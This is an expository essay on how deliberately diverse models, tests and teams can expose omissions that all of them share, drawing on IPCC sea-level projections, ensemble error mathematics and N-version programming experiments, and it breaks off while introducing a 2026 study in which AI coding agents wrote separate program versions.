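# Deliberate diversity of models, tests and research teams as a remedy for shared omissions

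## What a shared omission is and how deliberate diversity is meant to catch it

A shared omission is a process or possibility that all the models or methods in use in a field leave out. Models with the same gap can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction. One proposed remedy is deliberate diversity, in which researchers build models, tests and teams that differ on purpose, hoping that a mistake in one will not recur in the others. Climate scientists, software engineers, epidemiologists and AI safety researchers have tried or proposed some version of this.

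### The sea-level projections of 2007

Sea-level projections are a well-documented example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a range of sea-level rise between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099 for each of six emissions scenarios. Together, the ranges ran from 0.18 to 0.59 metres. Seawater expanding as it warms accounted for 70 to 75% of the central estimates, and ice on land for the rest.

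The ranges left out any future speed-up in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Floating ice shelves often hold back the glaciers behind them. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues pointed out that ice-sheet models captured neither this rapid collapse nor the way shelves hold glaciers back.

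The IPCC knew about the gap. Its projections included the extra ice flow measured between 1993 and 2003, which adds about 3.5 centimetres of sea-level rise over 110 years, but held it constant because, according to the report's technical summary, models of key processes "do not yet exist". It disclosed this in the heading above the published ranges, "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the accompanying text, the IPCC estimated that ice flow growing in step with temperature would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper ends of the ranges, and wrote that it could not exclude larger values or judge how likely they were.

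This disclosure was more candid than earlier practice. The reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001 had also left rapid ice loss out of their tables, but their authors had called a large Antarctic contribution unlikely, according to *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023). Oppenheimer and colleagues still objected that the 2007 ranges were narrower than those of 2001 and had lower upper bounds, which they thought gave policymakers the wrong impression. They blamed the drive for consensus, while the IPCC attributed the narrowing to better information about some contributions and a different treatment of uncertainties. A January 2008 letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading. Kopp and colleagues recount that British assessors compared their own high-end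 scenario with the extra 0.1 to 0.2 metres, while other users may have planned on the table alone.

The newest complete IPCC assessment dates from 2021, and the next is still in draft. Davies (2026), in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, describes a meeting in Tanzania in November 2026 that followed expert review of the first version. For very high emissions, the 2021 assessment gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 and could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. A separate dashed line on its chart shows the possible effect of the poorly understood ice processes. These figures use different scenarios, baseline years and a different kind of range from those of 2007, so the difference between the two reports does not measure the omission. The change in method is more telling, since the 2021 assessment presents several dissimilar treatments of the ice sheets side by side.

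### An omission that nobody has flagged

In 2007 the missing process had a name and could be listed in a column heading. An omission is harder to deal with when nobody knows that anything is missing. Such cases are difficult to document because nobody can record an omission until someone notices it.

The ozone hole is close to an example of a shared omission. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, scientists from 1974 onward based their projections of ozone loss on reactions between gases. In 1985 observers reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica that these projections had not anticipated. The loss turned out to depend on reactions that involve surfaces as well as gases, which most researchers had discounted years before and nearly all model simulations lacked. Comparing the models with one another had not revealed the omission before the observations did.

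Some scientists had worried about the discounted reactions, but assessments generally played down their concern. So a model that disagreed with the others would have helped only if somebody had also taken the disagreement seriously and reported it.

### Why more of the same does not help

A projection can go wrong through random error, through wrong parameter values, or through its structure. The three respond very differently to extra computing.

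Random error comes from chance. The climate fluctuates from decade to decade even when its causes don't change, and a single simulation produces only one of many possible sequences of fluctuations. Structural error comes from what a model contains and how its parts are connected. An ice-sheet model in which shelves never collapse has a structural error. The rate at which ocean water of a given temperature melts ice is a parameter, an adjustable number inside the model, and no value of it will make the shelves collapse.

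As an invented example, suppose the true rise will be 60 centimetres. Every available model leaves out a process that adds 15 centimetres, and chance scatters individual runs by about 8 centimetres on either side of their average. Averaging 16 runs reduces the typical chance error to 2 centimetres, and averaging 64 reduces it to 1. But the average still converges on 45 centimetres, because extra runs of the same models can't supply the missing process.

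Researchers can detect a wrong parameter by varying it across runs, but not by repeating a run with the same value. Coulon, Klose and colleagues (2025), for example, combined two models of the Antarctic ice sheet, systematically varied their parameters and the climate conditions, and calibrated the results against historical observations. This method can still only explore possibilities that at least one of the two models contains. Calibration can even make an omission harder to see, because a parameter may take a slightly wrong value that compensates for the missing process in past data. The model then matches the past, but the compensation may not work under future conditions.

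Climate scientists usually work with an ensemble, a set of models that they run on the same question to compare or combine the results. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) describe the hope that agreement among the models implies a robust result, and the more ambitious hope that the spread of results approximates the probability of different outcomes. A shared omission defeats both, since the models can agree because they all leave out the same process, and the spread then doesn't reflect that process's effect. To guard against this, an ensemble needs structural diversity, meaning models that differ in their assumptions, components, data or methods, and not only in their settings or names.

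### Averaging errors away and being warned by disagreement

Adding a dissimilar model can make the average more accurate. If one model runs 10 centimetres too high and another 10 too low, their mean is right. Averaging works well when errors fall on both sides of the truth, and how much it helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

A different model can also help when its result stands apart from the rest, because researchers can notice the disagreement and look for its cause. In the invented case, nine models might give 45 centimetres, while a tenth that includes the missing ice process, but crudely, gives 70. The average of all ten is 47.5, which is still 12.5 centimetres short of the true 60. Anyone who looks at the results separately can see that one is 25 centimetres higher than the other nine, and can ask what that model includes that the others lack. The tenth model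 is 10 centimetres too high, but this hardly reduces its value as a warning.

For omissions, the warning matters more than the average. Models that lack the same process tend to err on the same side, so averaging cancels little of the error, and a single model that differs has little effect on the mean. Cancellation can also hide an omission. Torbjörn Törnqvist's group at Tulane University checked the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of sea-level rise against satellite measurements. Heise's *Climate change* reported that the IPCC had projected about 8 centimetres and 9 had occurred, but that it had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres. Something else in the projection must have been about a centimetre too high. Because the total was nearly right, anyone who checked only the total would have had no reason to question the ice-sheet estimate.

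The 2021 assessment shows how to keep a disagreement visible. As Kopp and colleagues explain, it used different methods of projecting ice loss to produce separate probability distributions. Two were based on suites of ice-sheet models, one on a single model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse, and one on structured expert judgement. The assessment drew a box around the distributions instead of averaging them. At each level of probability, the box runs from the lowest value in any distribution to the highest, so it is wider where the methods disagree more. The likely range came from the suites of models alone, and a wider, low-confidence box also included the other two distributions.

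The caution was reasonable, because a model that differs from the rest may be wrong. The evidence for the cliff collapse was judged to be limited, and there was little agreement about it. Disagreement between models shows researchers where to look, but they need other evidence to find out which model is right. Models also don't always disagree when their methods differ. Abramowitz and colleagues note that two radically different treatments of a process can produce the same output if the rest of the model is insensitive to it. If every model in the ensemble lacks the process, there may be no disagreement at all.

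How much agreement between models is worth also depends on how much they share. In *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, Nauels, Möller and colleagues (2026) compared seven simplified sea-level models. They gave them all the same simulated warming, so that any differences came from the sea-level models themselves. The models agreed well on the expansion of seawater and on glaciers, which the researchers attributed largely to shared formulas and data. On Antarctica, where the designs differ most, the central estimates for 2100 under very high emissions ranged from almost nothing to more than half a metre.

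Agreement across that kind of difference is stronger evidence. Felicity McCormack of Monash University and her colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the rate of Antarctic ice loss in 2025 strongly predicts the rate over the next several decades in all the models behind the 2021 projections, including the extreme ones. I would not extend this to the whole century, because they also found, according to Xinhua's *Antarctica offers 30-50 year window to plan for sea level rise* (2026), that predictability declines later on, as rapid retreat becomes more likely.

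### Where diversity can enter, and how it comes about

Researchers can build in differences between models, evaluations or teams. BRICK, one of the seven models compared by Nauels and colleagues, illustrates the first. Most simplified models learn at least partly from the output of larger ones and can inherit their mistakes. To avoid this, BRICK's developers prefer to calibrate it on historical measurements alone. Its results may therefore reflect a process that the large models lack, provided that the process was already at work in the past.

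Evaluations differ when they can fail for different reasons. Comparing models with one another cannot reveal a process they all omit, but adding up the known contributions to sea-level rise and comparing the sum with the measured total might, even if nobody has thought of the missing process. When the IPCC made this comparison in 2007, the contributions for 1961 to 2003 fell 0.7 millimetres a year short of the observed 1.8, and the IPCC wrote that this might mean its projections were too low. The signal was weak because the uncertainty was as large as the shortfall, and it did not point to ice flow in particular.

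At the level of teams, Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that small groups, perhaps competing ones, write short reports on special risks such as the ice sheets. The reason is that people can share an omission as easily as computer code can. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctic ice might disintegrate, and the climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled that scientists who called the warning alarmist "were treated as being more authoritative". This is one participant's impression, but if it is right, adding researchers from the same community would have done little to bring the possibility back into the models.

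Much diversity arises by accident. The large international collections of climate models consist of whatever models institutions with the means and interest contribute. Abramowitz and colleagues use the field's term for these collections, "ensembles of opportunity". Nobody chose the models for their differences, and some are closely related.

An organiser can go further and separate the builders so that they cannot copy from one another. This prevents borrowed mistakes, but people with the same training and literature can still make the same mistake independently. Separation would probably have achieved little for ice flow in 2007, because the published research that every group would have consulted offered no basis for modelling the speed-up.

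Forced diversity means the organiser requires different methods. An Australian-led team has done something similar within a single project, according to Xinhua's *Australian-led team submits Antarctic ice-sheet projections for global sea-level estimates* (2026). The team designed its Antarctic simulations to show how different ways of modelling ice-shelf melt affect the projections, and expects to publish full results in 2027.

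Anyone who deliberately introduces diversity has to decide what should differ. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works and be independent elsewhere. This helps with ice shelves, which everyone knows are poorly understood. It would have helped less with ozone before 1985, when most researchers thought the relevant question was settled. To catch that kind of omission, an organiser would have to fund some groups to work from assumptions that most of their colleagues reject, knowing that many of the resulting models will be worse.

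## The mathematics of errors that coincide

Research groups that will often be wrong are worth funding only if they are wrong in different cases from everyone else. Simple algebra shows how much this difference matters, both for models that estimate a number and for programs that either work or fail.

### Bias, scatter and correlation

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, and each model's error has two parts. The first is a bias, b, which is the same for every model and includes the effect of a shared omission. The second is scatter, which differs from model to model, averages zero over many repetitions and has variance s² (the average of its square). The scatter of any two models has correlation r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

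The error of the models' average is b plus the mean of the N scatters. Squaring this and taking the expected value leaves b² plus the variance of the mean scatter, because the cross term is zero on average. The square of the sum of N scatters contains N squares, each worth s² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different models' scatters, each worth rs². Dividing by N² gives

expected squared error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

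Adding a model reduces only the term (1 − r)s²/N. The correlated part of the scatter, rs², and the term b² stay the same however many models there are.

The effective number of correlated models is the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance. The average of N models, each with error variance s² and pairwise error correlation r, has an error variance of s²(r + (1 − r)/N). For n independent models it is s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives N/(1 + (N − 1)r), so ten models with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such equivalents for sources whose errors are jointly normal, and found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

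| Correlation r | Ten models count as | A hundred models count as | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models counts as only two independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to people, and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. A negative correlation has the opposite effect. Two models with r = −0.5 count as four, because when one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low.

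The effective number describes only the random error. In the invented sea-level case, every model leaves out a process worth 15 centimetres, and random error scatters the results by about 8. If the random errors of ten such models are correlated at r = 0.5, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is 16.1 centimetres, against 17 for a single model. Infinitely many such models would reduce it only to 16.0. A single model that restored a third of the missing process, and so had a bias of 10 centimetres, would have a typical error of 12.8.

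The spread between the models does not reveal this shared error, because subtracting one model's result from another's removes b, along with whatever scatter the two have in common. The expected variance between models is s²(1 − r), which here means a spread of about 5.7 centimetres around an average that is typically off by 16. A higher correlation increases the error of the average and also draws the models closer together. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with what happened and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

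An omission can appear as bias, b, or as correlation, r, depending on whether one measures errors on a single question or across many. On a single question, the missing process pushes every model in the same direction, and that push is b. Across many questions, its effect may be large on some and absent on others. The average of these shared errors is then b, and their variation from question to question raises r. Forecasters can estimate both when they have a long record of outcomes, as with weekly epidemic forecasts, but not for a projection to 2100, because they have no outcome to compare it with.

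### What a dissimilar forecast adds

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. Spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. This identity holds regardless of where the errors come from.

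If the truth is 10 and two models forecast 14 and 16, their mean is 15 and its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Both forecasts are 1 away from the mean, so the spread (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, and 26 − 1 = 25. Adding a dissimilar model that forecasts 9 lowers the mean to 13 and its squared error to 9. The individual squared errors then average 17.7, and the spread rises to 8.7.

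Part of this improvement comes from the new model's accuracy. If it had forecast 11 instead of 9, it would have been equally close to the truth but on the same side as the other forecasts. The individual squared errors would still average 17.7, but the spread would be only 4.2 and the squared error of the mean would be 13.4. The further drop from 13.4 to 9 comes from the third model erring in the opposite direction from the other two.

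A third forecast of 24 would also differ from the first two, but it would raise both the spread, from 1 to 18.7, and the squared error of the mean, from 25 to 64. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for many ways of scoring errors, the expected error is average bias plus average variance minus diversity. It advises against maximising diversity because doing so can also raise the other two terms. For the N models with a common bias, the three terms are b², s² and s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/N), which combine to give the formula above.

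Researchers often cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work. Wood and colleagues call this an error, because the identity holds only for squared errors and averaged forecasts. When models vote on a category, no such subtraction applies in general, and the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are.

Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the true values. Because the squared error of the average can't be negative, the spread can never exceed the average squared error of the individual models. A large spread therefore proves that at least some of the models have large errors. A small spread doesn't show whether the models are accurate, because networks with a strong bias in common compute very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside their training data, as Krogh and Vedelsby note.

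They used this disagreement in an experiment. Five neural networks learned a simple square wave from examples. At each step, the researchers drew 800 random candidates and supplied the one on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned significantly better than one that received random examples. The experiment put into practice the idea that researchers can use disagreement to decide what to examine. But an input on which all five networks made the same mistake would have ranked near the bottom of the 800 candidates, because the networks would have agreed on it.

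### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Averages suit numerical estimates, but a program that decides whether to shut down a reactor either handles an input correctly or fails. Engineers who install two separately written versions hope the programs won't both fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development doesn't deliver this. They assigned every possible input x a number θ(x), which later authors call its difficulty: the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs written without any contact both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs that the programs meet in use, the probability of a coincident failure is the average of θ². This equals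 the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty:

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure for independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are harmless and that each of the remaining 1% makes a version fail with probability 0.1. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in a thousand. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent. If one version has just failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing rather than 0.1%. This correlation can arise even when the programmers haven't copied from each other and have made different mistakes. The second version is still worth having, since it catches nine out of ten of the first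 one's failures.

Eckhardt and Lee also studied systems in which several versions vote and the majority wins. In one of their hypothetical distributions, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions reduces this rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would fall by more than five orders if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 under independence. Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input on which 60% of programs fail, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions makes failure almost certain.

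These figures are all averages over the programs that a population of programmers might write. A particular pair may do much better or much worse, and nobody can observe θ without commissioning many versions of the same program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers can't calculate the chance of two versions failing together by multiplying their failure rates. They must measure it, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson did in an experiment with 27 programs.

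### Forcing the methods apart

In that model the teams work separately, but nothing makes them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to forced diversity, for example in programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x), and for one version of each kind

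P(both fail) = (average θA)(average θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

Two methods need almost entirely separate weak areas before their versions fail together as rarely as independent versions would. In the earlier example, each method is weak on 1% of inputs and fails on those with probability 0.1. If the weak areas coincide, both versions fail on 1 input in 10,000. If they overlap by half, the rate falls to 1 in 20,000, which is a useful gain but still 50 times the rate under independence. The overlap must shrink to a hundredth of each weak area to match independence, and the pair does better than that only if the overlap is smaller still. Littlewood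 and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect some benefit from real differences between teams and methods, but saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

A method can also be very different and still be too weak to help. Suppose that versions built with method A fail with probability 0.1 on the 1% of inputs that are hard for A, and never on other inputs. Versions built with method B fail with probability 0.5 on a separate 5% of inputs, and with probability 0.2 on the inputs that are hard for A. An A and a B then fail together on 2 inputs in 10,000, twice as often as two As. Littlewood and colleagues warn of such cases and of the reverse, in which two inferior but dissimilar methods beat any pairing of the two best.

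If nobody knows which method is better, mixing them is safer. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for an AA pair and a BB pair. The difference is half the average of (θA − θB)², which can't be negative. For systems in which one working version is enough, Littlewood and Miller found that builders should, other things being equal, spread the available methods evenly. With five versions and three methods, they should build two As, two Bs and a C rather than three As, a B and a C. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three versions must be right, where a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

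*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If all of them are run on the same test cases, for example, the remaining faults are in whatever those tests didn't cover.

A shared omission is the limiting case. If every method lacks the same process, every version fails on inputs where that process matters, so θ is 1 there. If those inputs make up 1% of the total, a single version fails on that 1%, and fifty versions would all fail on it together. Teams that never speak to each other may still share an omission because they work from the same specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that incomplete and ambiguous specifications were the major cause of common faults in early experiments with separately written programs.

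### Diversity against ability

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams concerns people searching for a solution together. Hong and Page (2004) summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In their theorem, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best. Each problem solver starts from some solution, searches in a fixed way and stops at one that is at least as good. Another solver can then continue from there, so the group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck. The theorem has three main conditions:

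- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population can find an improvement.
- One solver has a better average result than any other.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions and for some group sizes, randomly drawn solvers outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger pool. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so some member can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one. But in a large enough pool, the best solver appears so many times that the group of top performers consists entirely of its copies, which all get stuck in the same places.

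They also ran simulations in which the possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver looked for a higher value at three fixed distances ahead, up to 12 points away. Ten randomly chosen solvers working in relay reached 94.5 on average, while the ten best reached 92.6. With groups of 20, the averages were 94.7 and 93.8, and the gap narrowed as the group of the best became more varied.

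In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts and showed that the theorem is false as stated. In her counterexample, solvers move back and forth between two solutions of equal value, which meets the formal version of the second condition without improving anything. Ruling out equal values repairs the theorem, but she considered the repaired version trivial. By assumption, a group that includes every solver succeeds and copies of one solver sometimes fail, so the first group does better. If a pool of 10,000 consists of copies of six distinct solvers, the theorem might compare 50 drawn at random with the best 50. That comparison is no guide to hiring, because employers don't choose among copies of the same few applicants.

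Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but credited it to the random selection of solvers rather than their diversity. She argued that the theorem doesn't apply to the simulation because all the solvers will very probably get stuck at the same point on the circle. She also built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

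There are replies to both criticisms. Hong and Page had already written that cloned top performers are a by-product of the simplified, finite theorem, and that in a more general version the top performers are only similar. Romaniega (2023) is not persuaded, and argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability beats diversity in a similar framework with more realistic assumptions, including no clones.

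Defenders of Hong and Page can answer that their simulation used a poor measure of diversity. The measure compares the solvers' distances position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although both solvers look ahead by the same three distances. A group can therefore get the maximum score and still leave many distances untried. This is a good answer to Thompson's test, but it also makes the diversity scores Hong and Page reported weak evidence for their explanation.

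Later simulations suggest that whether diverse groups outperform groups of the best performers depends on the problem. Groups of the best performers tended to do better where good solutions lay close to other good ones, but a larger pool of search methods favoured diverse groups again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the original models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The kind of task also seems to matter. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity more important for estimating quantities and ability more important for hard technical problems.

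Romaniega also dismisses as empty Hong and Page's "diversity prediction theorem", which is another name for the Krogh–Vedelsby identity. That seems too harsh. The identity is only algebra and doesn't show how to find a useful dissenter, but it gives the exact amount that a given set of forecasts gains from averaging.

The second condition of Hong and Page's theorem matters more for shared omissions than the dispute over clones does. It requires that wherever the others get stuck, somebody in the population can find an improvement. A shared omission violates this condition because nobody in the population has the missing approach, and drawing more people at random from that population won't supply it.

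### What a claim of diversity has to show

Anyone who claims to have diversified needs evidence that the errors differ. Different names, programming languages or institutions are at most a reason to expect that. For numerical models, the evidence is how strongly their errors correlate on cases with known outcomes, and the figure to report is the effective number of independent models.

For systems that pass or fail, the evidence is the rate of joint failure, and showing that this rate is low takes a lot of testing. If two versions run on n random inputs without failing together, the true joint rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such inputs, and below one in a million takes about 3 million. The test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive in use, since a test that includes too few hard cases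 will make the versions look more independent than they are.

The comparison must also include accuracy, because a model can differ from the others by being less accurate. The useful test is whether the combined system does better with the new model than with another model built by the best existing method.

A low measured correlation between the models' errors doesn't rule out a shared omission, because the measurement comes from past cases in which the missing process may have been inactive. An ice-sheet model without shelf collapse makes no error from that omission while the shelves hold. Anyone who claims protection against omissions therefore also has to list the assumptions that all the models still share and find a check that doesn't depend on them. The IPCC's 2007 comparison of the summed contributions to sea-level rise with the measured rise was such a check.

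## Experiments with separately written programs and separately trained AI models

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. In this technique, N-version programming, the system follows the majority of the versions or, with only two, treats a disagreement as an alarm. Advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently, though nobody had yet run an experiment designed to test this. Some concluded that each version would need less testing, and someone suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

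### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write a version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program determines whether radar echoes come from a threatening object and, if so, signals the launch of an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using rules supplied with each input.

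The students worked in Pascal from a specification that an earlier study had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of the 28th program. The researchers estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of use.

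Each of the 27 programs was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was 100.5 standard deviations, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

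Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Voting still reduced failures: a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who assume independence will overestimate the reliability of N-version programming, but they did not conclude that the method was useless.

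### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the technique, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson answered these critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results.

The critics argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had given different results. In a UCLA study with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote fails when versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults look alike. The UCLA papers reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. A NASA-led group that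 included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

The critics also called the programs casual classroom work, too small and too lightly tested. The published failure rates don't support the charge of poor quality. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA test data may have contained more hard cases. The specification for the six-program study was 64 pages long, compared with six pages for Knight and Leveson's, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers less room to differ. Using students is a fair objection, but it applies equally to the critics' experiments. The most experienced real-time programmer among Knight and Leveson's subjects made several of the same mistakes as the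 others.

Another objection, from Mark Joseph, was that voting produces a wrong result only when versions make similar errors, because dissimilar wrong answers leave no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no output when one is required has also failed. Who is right depends on the system. An interceptor that does not launch when needed has failed, but the Swedish railway used its second program to reveal errors and turned its signals red when the two programs disagreed.

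### Why the same inputs defeated different programmers

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different answers at limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

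Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. In other cases, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are special cases for several parts of the calculation. For example, three points that lie almost on a line form an angle close to 180 degrees and define a very large circle, so they can cause errors in both angle and circle calculations. Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent such failures.

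If failures come from special inputs, changing the input may help more than changing the program. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes a pilot study in which Knight and Paul Ammann moved each radar point a tiny distance in a random direction and reran the same faulty program. This worked well for some faults and poorly for others, depending on how far they moved the points and how large the region of failing inputs was. It takes much less work than writing a second program. But a missing process usually affects all the neighbouring inputs too, so small changes to the input wouldn't reveal it.

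### Attempts to make the programs more different

Two UCLA experiments separated the programmers and also made them use different materials. In the first, programmers wrote 18 versions from three specifications, one in English, one in a program design language and one in a formal specification language. According to Knight and Leveson's summary, the average version failed on 27% of the 100 test inputs and a majority vote of three versions failed on 20%, a small improvement. The same person had written all three specifications, so anything that person misunderstood or left out could have passed into every version.

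The second was the six-program study cited by the critics, in which each version was written in a different programming language. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the specification fixed the algorithms, so the versions differed mostly in syntax, such as how procedures passed values to each other. The study didn't measure coincident failures, so it shows little about forced diversity in languages. It shows nothing about forced diversity in algorithms.

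Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report a much better result in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. In Hong Kong in 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates wrote a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. NASA's 20 teams had worked on the same problem 17 years earlier, from an early specification that still contained errors. Thirty of the Hong Kong programs got through 100,000 random inputs without failing. None of the 57 coincident failures involved more than two programs.

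Cai and colleagues estimated that a majority of three would be 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single program, compared with 80 to 330 times in the NASA project. But they wrongly took a three-version system to be 11 times as reliable as a two-version one, because 34 programs form about 11 times as many triples as pairs. Each pair belongs to 32 triples, and when both of its members fail, they outvote the third program in all 32. A majority of three therefore fails about three times as often as a two-version system that needs only one working version. Correcting the error lowers the range to roughly 30 to 650 times, which overlaps with the NASA range.

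The raw counts are still encouraging. A single program failed on about 1,390 inputs per million, and a majority of three failed on about 3. Knight and Leveson's formula, applied to the individual failure rates, predicts about 63 coincident failures if the programs fail independently, and 57 occurred. But this comparison rests on only three programs that failed more than twice, and one of those was so poorly written that the researchers had left it out of an earlier study.

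Testing before the final trial had found many other shared faults, some of which had also appeared in the NASA project. For example, the program has to reduce each sensor reading to 12 bits before using it. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left this step out, even though the two projects took place on different continents, in different decades and in different programming languages. In both projects, the shared faults occurred most often in the display routine, even though it was one of the easiest parts. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers neglected it because it seemed simple and unimportant.

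### AI coding agents as the programmers

Writing dozens of versions used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI has made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. It used the original specification and 23 models in five agent systems. Each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

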